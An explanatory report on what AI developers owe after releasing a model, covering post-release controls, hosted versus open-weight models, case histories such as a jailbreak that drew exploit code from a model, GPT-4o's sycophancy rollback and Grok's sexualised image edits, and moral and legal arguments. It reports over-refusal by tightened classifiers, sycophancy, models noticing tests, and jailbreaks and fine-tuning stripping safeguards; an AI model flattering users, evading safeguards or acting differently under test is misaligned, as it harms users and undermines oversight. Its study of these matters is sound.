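# Responsibility of AI Developers for Harms from Capabilities They Have Already Released

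## What can a developer still do about a capability after release?

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program that has learned patterns from very large amounts of data, which lets it do many kinds of task, such as answering questions, writing code and producing images. Companies cannot foresee everything people will do with these models, and some harms and kinds of misuse come to light only weeks or months after release. What a company then owes its users and everyone else is a question for law, regulators and ethics, and much of the answer depends on what the company can still do about a model that people are already using.

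### Models, developers and copies

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". This generality makes responsibility hard to assign. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that such a model can write children's stories, draft legal documents or help an employer choose between applicants, and that each use carries different risks. The developer may not know about any of these uses, whereas a firm that sells software for screening job applicants at least knows what the software is for.

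The developer is the organisation that trains a model and decides how to release it. A deployer is a business or person that builds the model into a product or service, or uses it in its work, and a user is anyone who sends requests to the model. One company can be both developer and deployer. OpenAI, for example, develops the GPT models and also runs ChatGPT. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software. A developer can often change the surrounding software without retraining the model.

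Training produces a long list of numbers called weights, and anyone who has them can run the model and change it. With a hosted model, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls or contracts for, and users send requests over the internet. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them elsewhere. As a middle option, some developers keep the weights but let customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples.

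### The measures

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, gives an early and fairly complete account of the options. It sorts a developer's possible responses into five groups: restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, limits on its features, bans on certain purposes, and shutdown. The authors adapted their procedure from cybersecurity. The developer decides in advance what would trigger a response, who may order it and what customers will use instead. It monitors how the model behaves and how people use it. When something goes wrong, it carries out the response and tells customers and the authorities. Afterwards, it repairs the model, restores service and reviews the failure.

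In one of their invented cases, a company lets customers send more requests each hour. Users find that agent software, which lets the model work through long tasks by itself, now runs properly instead of stalling after a few minutes. Journalists discover that someone is using these agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company brings back a limit for everybody except approved customers, such as emergency services, and keeps it for several months while it tracks down the culprits.

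A developer can use the full range of measures on a model it hosts, but each has limits. The first is monitoring, since a company can hardly respond to misuse it hasn't noticed. It can keep logs and run software that flags suspicious requests, though Bengio and colleagues report that some misuse is hard to detect, for instance when a user breaks a harmful task into harmless-looking steps. Changing the filters that screen requests and answers is probably the quickest fix and reaches every user at once, but filters still fail against some deliberate attacks. Retraining changes the model itself, though often less than one would hope. O'Brien and colleagues note that training on human feedback, a standard method, steers a model away from dangerous outputs without removing the underlying capability.

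A rollback replaces the current version with an earlier one, as OpenAI did with its model GPT-4o in April 2025. This works only if the earlier version lacks the fault or dangerous capability.

A developer can restrict who may use the model or for what, and can ban the accounts of people who misuse it. Both depend on knowing who the users are, which is harder when they reach the model through a deployer's product. A warning leaves the model unchanged and relies on the people who receive it to act. Withdrawal ends further supply of the model, so whatever deployers have built on it stops working. O'Brien and colleagues think a sudden shutdown could itself cause deaths in certain industries, which is one reason they want developers to reserve the right to take such steps in their contracts from the start. Recall means getting back or disabling copies that users already hold. It rarely applies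 to a hosted model unless the developer has given the weights to a business partner.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) leaves out open-weight models because restrictions on them are "largely unenforceable". It explains that once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer loses all the controls a host would have over that copy, from rate limits to discontinuing the model.

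| Measure | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Watch use | Yes, through logs and automatic flags | Only indirectly, for example by looking at modified copies on public websites |
| Change filters | Yes, for all users at once | The developer can publish a filter; whoever runs the model can switch it off |
| Retrain | Yes, and the new version can replace the old | The developer can publish a new version; old copies keep working |
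| Roll back | Yes, if a safer earlier version exists | Not for copies already downloaded |
| Restrict | Yes, by user, rate, feature or purpose | Through licence terms, which are hard to enforce |
| Ban accounts | Yes | No; running a downloaded copy requires no account |
| Warn | Yes, directly | Yes, by public notice |
| Withdraw | Yes | In part; official downloads stop, but other people can still pass copies on |
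| Recall | Seldom needed | No reliable method |

Warning people is the only measure that works in much the same way for open-weight models, and even then the developer may have no list of people to warn. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the GPT-4o rollback with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month and which the company could not have taken back.

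Work since 2023 has mostly extended this scheme. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling models in use, and found that the basic technology for fifteen of them is already in commercial operation. That count assumes a cooperative deployer and a user of low to middling ability. Ansari rates none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, write that if a developer decides after release that an open-weight model is unacceptably dangerous, the response must shift to the wider ecosystem. In practice, that means relying on the websites that distribute models, the deployers who run them, and techniques for tracing a modified copy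 back to its original.

It is less clear that companies are ready to use these measures. One company's safety policy mentions rollback, discontinuation and, as a last resort, removal from the market, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that it needs more detail on what would trigger such a step. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than twenty leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, and incident response plans came third among the most cost-effective things the field could still develop. O'Brien and colleagues had called for such plans nearly three years earlier.

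There is even less evidence on which measures reduce harm. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) collected 9,705 entries from three public repositories of AI incidents and classified the responses in 6,893 of them. They had to add categories such as restrictions, lawsuits and denial to an existing scheme, and roughly four in five classified entries contained at least one response in the new categories. But the data come from media articles, and a report that a company announced a restriction doesn't establish that the company carried it out or that anyone was safer afterwards.

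### Why risk can grow while the weights stay the same

Tests miss some dangers that are already present at release. O'Brien and colleagues expect this because the range of possible uses is too wide to test, some problems appear only when a model interacts with other systems, and some take time to develop. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed. In other cases, the danger increases after release even though the developer has not changed the weights.

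A model that only answers questions can become considerably more capable without further training when someone connects it to a web browser, gives it a memory and lets it act in a loop. Engineers call this surrounding software scaffolding. Phrasing requests better, known as better prompting, has a similar effect. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much extra training computation would have improved performance by the same amount. Most of the techniques it surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some more than a twentyfold increase. These figures cover older techniques and are based on benchmark scores, so they are only indirect evidence about harm. Ansari adds that users can improve results by using more computing power when they run a model, letting it attempt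 a problem many times or reason about it for longer.

Fine-tuning is a partial exception, because it changes the weights of the fine-tuned copy but not the original. It can remove the safeguards that limit harmful use. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training, and other research in which ordinary, harmless data weakened it by accident. A deployer with no bad intentions can therefore end up with a more dangerous model than the one the developer tested.

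The amount of harm also depends on how widely a model is used. Suppose a model gives seriously harmful advice in one conversation out of a million. At 10,000 conversations a day, that happens about once every hundred days. At 100 million a day, it happens a hundred times a day, though the model is no worse than before. The setting matters too, since a mistake that is a nuisance in a hobby project may injure someone in a hospital. People also discover uses that nobody had thought of, and anyone who reads about them can copy them. In the hypothetical case of the raised request limit, the model never changed.

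Another company's model can make a released model riskier. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a hosted model that has run safely for six months until attackers defeat its filters with inputs written using a rival's leaked model.

Developers may be relying on the wrong events to decide when to retest a released model. According to *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), leading companies already test their models with strong scaffolding, but they test again largely in response to events in training, such as a finished training run. A jump in danger caused by somebody else's software wouldn't prompt a new test. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) recommends continuous logging and monitoring instead, with thresholds set in advance for when the developer must step in.

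### Three senses of responsibility

Calling a developer responsible for harm from a released model may be a moral claim that the company deserves blame or ought to put things right, regardless of what the law requires. It may instead mean that the company is liable, so a court can order it to compensate the injured person. Or it may mean that the company owes a duty to a regulator, such as a statutory duty to report a serious incident, and that a public authority can penalize it for failing to report. A company can easily be responsible in one of these senses but not another. For example, it may miss a reporting deadline without making anybody's injury worse, or deserve blame for conduct that no law covers.

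Most claims for accidental harm rest on negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person has to show that the defendant had a legal duty to take such care towards people in their position, and that it breached that duty. They also have to show causation, which means that the harm would not have happened without the breach and that the two are connected closely enough to justify liability. American lawyers call the second part of causation proximate cause. Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable company in the defendant's place would have expected harm of that kind, and foreseeability can affect duty, breach and proximate cause.

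A common practice can still be unreasonable. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but a radio was cheap compared with the cargo lost for lack of one, and the court found a breach. The paper concludes that voluntary AI safety standards may already carry weight in court. By the same reasoning, a developer that never checks how people use its model could not defend itself merely by showing that its competitors don't check either.

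Strict liability is liability for harm whether or not the defendant was careless. It applies in parts of product liability, the law that holds manufacturers and sellers liable for harm caused by defective products. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, such as a bottle with a cracked neck. It has a design defect, which affects every unit, if the design itself is unreasonably dangerous, typically because a safer, feasible alternative existed. It has a warning defect if the maker failed to give adequate instructions or warnings about foreseeable risks. Some legal systems also impose a post-sale duty, which arises or continues after the manufacturer has supplied the product.

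### An invented timeline

Suppose a developer releases a model on day 0 and learns of a dangerous use on day 90. On day 120, somebody uses the model that way and a person is injured. What was the developer obliged to do on each date?

On day 0, the developer did not know about the use, so its responsibility at that point depends on whether it should have foreseen the use and whether it kept the means to respond later, such as logs, a contract that permits restrictions, or an earlier version to fall back on. On day 90, the developer learns of the use and has thirty days to act. It might warn its customers that afternoon, tighten a filter within the week, or withdraw the model and cut off every deployer who relies on it. How much it was obliged to do presumably depends on how bad the danger looked and how much each response would burden other people. If signs of the use had been in the company's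 logs since day 40 and nobody looked, the dispute would be about when it should have known.

By day 120, someone is asking for compensation, and a regulator may be expecting a report. With a hosted model, the injured person can argue that a restriction on day 90 would have prevented the injury. But if whoever caused it had downloaded an open-weight model on day 10, nothing the developer did on day 90 would have changed that copy, though a warning might have helped if the victim saw it. The injured person would then have difficulty proving that the developer's inaction on day 90 caused the injury, and may have to argue instead that the company should have released the model differently on day 0, or not at all.

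## When have released models been restricted or withdrawn, and what happened?

The best-documented cases all concern hosted models. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models three days after releasing them, because the US government had ordered it to keep foreigners from using them. Earlier, OpenAI had rolled back and later retired GPT-4o, xAI had limited how its chatbot Grok could edit photographs, and Character.AI had stopped minors from chatting freely with its characters.

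### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: three days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that use it for defence, through Project Glasswing. Fable 5 went to the general public. Its safeguards include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that act as filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company set them to block many harmless requests as well, to leave a margin for error.

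Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised the jailbreak on Thursday 11 June during a call with White House officials about another matter. Jassy spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the same day.

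Anthropic and the Trump administration disagree about what came next. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic describes a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday in which the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and wouldn't say what the threat was. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, gives Sacks's version alongside the company's. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*, which follows reporting by Politico, says senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to secure a voluntary takedown. Nobody disputes that Anthropic argued against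 a takedown on the grounds that the jailbreak was narrow and other companies' models could do the same things.

The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred foreign nationals in any country, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model without a government licence. Americans could still use both, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so the company cut off everybody. Simon Willison, a software developer, was running a script that evening that greeted the model about once a minute. Willison (2026) recorded in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the script got its last reply just before 9:59 p.m., and then an error message recommending the older Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed available.

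The government's order to restrict Fable 5 led to the model's withdrawal. Better identity checks might have kept it available to some Americans, but probably not all. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's advice to businesses, warns that the order could also cover indirect use through a deployer's product. If a sales tool sends requests to Fable 5 on behalf of a foreign contractor, checking the account holder's nationality doesn't settle whether the use is lawful.

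### The government's reasons and the objections

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the order, wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's export regulations also let it notify a particular company by letter that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence.

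Lawyers doubted that either provision applied this broadly. When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, they receive text, but the weights stay on Anthropic's computers, so it isn't obvious that anything else has been exported. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 treating remote use of cloud software as outside export control, and that Congress was considering a bill to give it power over such use. The firm also found no precedent for using a rule about military intelligence in particular countries to require a licence for every foreign person worldwide.

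Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers that the government might reply that access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because a rival can put enormous numbers of questions to the model and train its own on the answers, a technique called distillation. The essay argues against this on the grounds that the regulations already exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary software from the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the original code from it.

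The procedure also drew complaints. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that no other department had reviewed the order and that the law required no such review, S&P Global (2026) reported. Kessler denied that the order rested on Jassy's phone call and said it came from the government's own evaluation of the risk. Representative Gregory Meeks objected that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of setting rules that apply equally to everyone. Anthropic had made a similar point on the night of the shutdown. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by statute.

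Some evidence suggests that the jailbreak was not especially dangerous. When Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, many weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked for the kind of help network defenders ask for every day. This evidence comes from Anthropic and an expert it consulted, but the government has publicly offered little to counter it.

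It's harder to say whether Anthropic should have paused the model while everyone checked the jailbreak. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Anthropic had also spent two months saying publicly that models of this class were too dangerous for general release. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes a security researcher who thought a government was bound to take such descriptions literally eventually. A short pause doesn't look like an absurd request, given that it was a Friday afternoon and the extent of the jailbreak wasn't fully known. A worldwide order with no end date is much harder to justify given what has come out since.

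### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that let certain trusted partners, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again but left the controls on Fable 5 in place. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, almost three weeks after it became unavailable.

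In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by the company's figures, blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The company admits that the classifier also blocks harmless coding work more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* records complaints within days that Fable 5 was refusing basic biology questions and had become more restrictive about code.

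Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, to report significant jailbreaks quickly, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, which Anthropic and the government had lacked during their dispute in June. Under the draft, the rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work is needed to turn it into a real attack, and how easily other people could find it.

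No court decided whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a startup with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. So the government could try a similar order again. In July, Kessler reminded companies that the government has tools to limit the spread of their models.

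### GPT-4o: a quick rollback and a slow retirement

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o that it had finished releasing on 25 April. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg example in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations about hunger and received them.

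OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. During training, a model becomes more likely to give the kinds of answers that score well. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users tend to like agreeable answers. The company thinks that this and several other changes together weakened the score that had been keeping flattery in check. Results from automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the model.

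By Sunday the company could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation), and this quickly softened the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults. The episode lasted about four days. Users lost very little, since they got back a model they had been using the week before.

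The rollback removed a bad update, but GPT-4o kept its warm manner, and many people had grown attached to it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT with no transition period. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying customers. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it did so as planned.

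OpenAI (2026) gave ordinary business reasons for retiring GPT-4o, writing that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day and that newer models now offered the warmth people had asked for. GPT-4o had also raised safety concerns. OpenAI had earlier said that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o partly by reducing unhealthy emotional reliance, and by the time of the retirement it was facing lawsuits over harm to GPT-4o users. But the retirement is hard to classify as a safety withdrawal, because OpenAI kept a version of the model available to software developers through its API, which lets other programs send requests to the model.

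### Character.AI and Grok: restricting one group or one use

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI, whose users hold conversations with invented characters, announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, they could chat for up to two hours a day, a limit the company planned to reduce in stages. Adults kept full access, and minors could still use other features, such as making videos and stories with the characters. The company was facing lawsuits from families, one of them over the suicide of a fourteen-year-old. To enforce the ban, it had to introduce checks on users' ages, so it faced a problem similar to the one Anthropic later had with nationality.

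xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which then also owned the social network X, tried to restrict a single use. From late December 2025, people on X asked the chatbot Grok to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared in bikinis or less. Grok posted the results in public. On 9 January 2026, xAI limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers. That may have reduced the volume, but it left the capability on sale, and the British government said so. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok altogether. On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for anyone, whether they paid or not.

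Even then, reporters who tested Grok over the following weeks obtained some sexualised images of real people. Grok was available on X, in its own app and on its own website, and a block on one doesn't affect the others. A filter also has to detect whether a photograph shows a real person and how revealing the clothing is, whereas a rollback doesn't require assessing individual requests.

### How long it took

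| Case | Who decided | What prompted it | Time from decision or order to effect | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI | User complaints and internal monitoring | Hours for new instructions; about 24 hours for the rollback | The older version stayed |
| GPT-4o removal, August 2025 | OpenAI | Launch of GPT-5 | Immediate | OpenAI restored it for paying users within days |
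| Open-ended chat for minors, late 2025 | Character.AI | Lawsuits and public concern about teenagers | About four weeks, by design | Minors kept other features |
| Grok image editing, January 2026 | xAI | Sexualised images of real people | Two steps, five days apart | Some such images still got through |
| GPT-4o retirement, February 2026 | OpenAI | Low use; newer models | 15 days' notice | It stayed out of ChatGPT; a version remained in the API |
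| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | US government, then Anthropic | Amazon's jailbreak report | Under five hours from the written order | Both returned in stages by 1 July, with tighter safeguards on Fable 5 |

A developer that hosts its model can evidently switch it off in an evening, even when many people are using it. In most of these cases, noticing the problem and agreeing that it was serious took longer than the technical work. OpenAI took a weekend to conclude that its update was bad and only a few hours to reduce the effect. If a hosted model causes harm, the company will therefore struggle to argue that it had no time to act once it knew, though it may well argue that it hadn't known or that acting would have hurt other people.

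Precise restrictions take longer to apply than cutting off everyone, and they let more prohibited use through. They require the company to know a user's nationality or age, or whether a photograph shows a real person. A company that hasn't prepared for this must either do too little or cut off everyone. Lifting a restriction can also be slow. Anthropic complied with the order in under five hours but took more than two weeks to get it lifted.

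### What withdrawal costs the people who rely on a model

Legion, which makes software that drafts legal documents, said in its lawsuit that losing Fable 5 caused it "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable*. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using the model when it disappeared. It's difficult to know how much weight to give these statements, because Fable 5 had been out for barely three days, Opus 4.8 was still available, and Legion was asking a court for help. A business that had built on the model for a year would have had a much stronger case.

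The harm to people who defend computer systems is easier to believe. More than 80 security executives and experts had signed a letter against the order by Sunday 14 June, and nearly 150 had signed two days later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). A model has difficulty telling apart finding a flaw to repair it and finding one to attack. Moussouris argued that any fix for the Amazon jailbreak would make the model less useful to defenders, and the extra refusals after 1 July suggest that this was right. The organisations in Project Glasswing, which were using Mythos 5 to repair their own software, also lost it for at least two weeks. Attackers lost access to Fable 5 in the same period, which should be weighed against the harm to defenders, but nobody seems to have measured either effect.

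Users often felt the loss of GPT-4o personally. It had been in ChatGPT for 641 days, 451 of them as the default model. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025. About 13% described depending on the model for work, for example as a partner in a creative business, and about 27% described an emotional attachment. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, and 28% called it irreplaceable.

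These figures describe people who chose to post under a protest hashtag. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimates that 0.1% of ChatGPT's daily users could be around 100,000 people. So the studies show what kinds of loss people felt, but not how common or severe it was. A clinical psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that most healthy users would probably be fine, while some could grieve as they would for a friend. Some users were already trying to rebuild GPT-4o on their own computers.

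A restriction can do similar damage even when the product stays available. In 2023 the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) reviews earlier research reporting that some users mourned as if their companion had become someone else. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) calls Character.AI's ban on minors much needed, but reports that several users described it as "absolute hell". Losing a chatbot could itself be risky for a teenager who has come to rely on it during a bad period.

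Users' strong attachment to a model isn't necessarily a reason to keep it running, because the attachment may be part of the harm. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. On that view, their protest is partly a result of the tuning, but they would still need help with the transition.

Warning users before withdrawing a model seems to help. *Disrupted Companionship* describes research in which people felt less loss when they were warned that an immersive AI interaction would end, especially if they were strongly attached. Warnings don't prevent anger, though. Wu found that posting peaked in February 2026, when users had had two weeks' notice, rather than in August, when they had had none. A developer can also give notice only if the withdrawal isn't urgent. OpenAI could keep GPT-4o running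 for another two weeks because it didn't regard the model as an emergency. If a jailbreak gives access to dangerous capabilities, attackers can use it throughout the notice period.

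## Why might a developer be morally responsible for harm from a released model?

Restricting or withdrawing a model burdens the people who rely on it, so the developer needs a good reason to do so. It also needs a reason to think that it should be the one to act, even though someone else may have misused the model. Most specialists put the main responsibility on developers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated how responsible different groups were for 24 risks. On nearly all of them, the median expert rated developers of general-purpose models "highly" to "primarily" responsible, and rated users "moderately" responsible at most. One expert's reason was that developers choose a model's design and default settings.

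There are at least five arguments for holding a developer morally responsible for harm from a released model: the developer created the risk, could foresee the harm, knows more about it than anyone else, can still reduce it, and profits from the model. Not all of these apply in every case, and some change after release.

### Creating the risk

The argument from risk creation has two premises and a conclusion:

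1. By training and releasing the model, the developer exposed other people to a danger.
2. Anyone who has exposed others to a danger has a stronger duty than a bystander to prevent the harm, even if they did nothing wrong at the time.
3. So a developer that learns of such a danger has a stronger duty to act than other people who could help.

The second premise is the controversial one. Hanna (2015), in *Doing, Allowing, and the Moral Relevance of the Past*, raised a puzzle about it, which Unruh develops in *Letting Climate Change*. Someone poisons a teapot one morning. The victim will drink from it that afternoon unless the poisoner warns them, but the poisoner could instead use that time to save two drowning strangers. Unruh's intuition is that the poisoner should warn the victim, even though this saves fewer people. A passer-by facing the same choice should presumably save the two strangers.

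Unruh then changes the example so that the poisoner is innocent. One of the victims had mislabelled a jar, and the poisoner mistook the arsenic for sugar. On learning of the mistake, the poisoner should still hurry back to the teapot before helping strangers. Unruh compares this to Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child despite taking every precaution. We don't blame the driver, but we expect more from them than from a bystander.

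The philosopher Ingmar Persson worries that this is self-indulgent, because it seems to put keeping one's own hands clean above saving lives. Unruh replies that we have special obligations to people we have wronged by putting them at risk. This reply is weaker for the innocent poisoner, who arguably hasn't wronged anybody, so Unruh has to rely on the lorry driver case instead. Still, it would be very strange for someone to discover that they had poisoned a teapot and treat it as an emergency they had no part in.

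The duty has limits. The poisoner may not run over somebody on the road to reach the teapot in time. Similarly, a developer can't justify every harm to its users by the harm it is trying to prevent, though it is debatable whether ending a service harms them or only stops helping them. But the duty doesn't require certainty. Unruh thinks that someone who is only 75% sure the powder was arsenic may go back and pour away the tea, even if this means leaving five strangers who have definitely swallowed arsenic. That seems a lot to give up on a suspicion, but a developer clearly shouldn't wait for proof before it acts.

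A developer's responsibility changes little if the people who approved the release have since left the company. Unruh describes a city council that bought cheap, faulty railway switchboards years ago and now fails to replace them. The council is letting its own earlier decision cause harm, whereas a campaign group that could have pressed for replacements is merely failing to prevent that harm.

If anything, the poisoned teapot example understates the responsibility of a developer that hosts its model. The poisoner acted once, in the morning, whereas a hosting company produces every answer on computers it controls. If it learns of a dangerous use and changes nothing, it continues to supply the answers that make that use possible. The developer of an open-weight model is more like the poisoner, except that the poisoner could go back to the teapot, while the developer may have no way to withdraw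 the model.

### Foresight, knowledge, control and profit

Foresight is mainly a reason for blame. A developer that could have expected a harm and taken reasonable precautions is at fault if it took none. At release, the developer may know only that some people will misuse the model somehow. A few months later, it may have reports and examples of a particular misuse, which it can no longer call unforeseeable.

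Knowledge also matters when only one party can see a danger. Nobody else can guard against it, so that party should either act or tell the others. A company that hosts a model can be in this position because it has the logs, the test results and the details of training. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) proposes that a developer which keeps its practices closed should be legally responsible for every reported effect of its model unless it can show that the model wasn't the cause. Developers that register their practices with a public authority would instead have to meet a recognised standard. It seems fair to put the burden of proof on whoever holds the evidence. Holding a company responsible for every effect is harder to defend, since even a careful company couldn't have prevented some of them.

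Someone who controls a danger can have a duty to prevent harm from it, even if they didn't create it. The Hong Kong legal guide CLIC describes a landowner who was liable when lightning set a tree on fire and the fire spread to the neighbours' land. The moral premise is that a person who can prevent serious harm without an unreasonable burden ought to do so. This is a much weaker reason to hold a developer responsible once it has published its model's weights.

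A developer that can't recall its released weights can reasonably say that it lacks control over them now, but it gave up that control by choice and still has to justify doing so. Unruh discusses an agent who expects to face a hard decision about whether to undo an earlier act, and who can disable the undo button in advance. Unruh suggests that if we ought to reverse our wrong decisions when we can, then plausibly we ought not to make them irreversible.

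According to the argument from profit, whoever gains from a risky activity shouldn't leave other people to bear the harm it causes. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, note that civil law often takes account of who benefited and who could have intervened. By itself, this argument is fairly weak. It supports compensating people for harm better than it supports any particular safeguard. Users benefit too, and a developer that gives its weights away may earn nothing from them directly. Profit becomes more troubling after the company learns of a harm, because it then has a financial reason to decide that the harm isn't serious.

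### A duty to look for harm

A developer may not be able to avoid responsibility by choosing not to look for harm, even if knowing about the harm would make it more responsible. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that for many hosted assistants, not looking is itself a breach of fiduciary duty. A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who has power over another person's interests and must use it for that person's benefit.

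Lange starts from the power developers have over long-term users. The developer decides how an assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it changes. Users can't check these decisions or protect themselves against them, and over months they come to rely on the assistant. A fiduciary relationship also requires an undertaking to act in the other person's interest, since employers have this kind of power over employees without thereby becoming their fiduciaries. Lange argues that a developer gives this undertaking by designing an assistant that offers advice or companionship and seems to care about the user, even if the terms of service deny it.

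Four duties follow: loyalty, care, good faith and candour. The duty of care includes a duty to investigate. Suppose a user who is prone to delusions talks to a chatbot for weeks, and the chatbot keeps agreeing. No single exchange looks alarming, and the user is badly placed to notice the change. The pattern shows up only in data from many conversations, which the developer can analyse and the user can't. Lange argues that a developer that could detect such a pattern and doesn't try breaches this duty, even if it could not have prevented the harm.

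This would require closer observation of users, which would give the developer still more power over them. A company could also build a system that hides such patterns and say that it was protecting privacy. Lange argues that the company's real reason decides whether this is legitimate, and that the company should document its reasons for others to review. But a company may well want both to protect privacy and to hide the patterns. Lange's proposal for claims about cost is more practical, because independent reviewers should see the monitoring systems and the company's cost figures before anyone accepts that monitoring isn't feasible.

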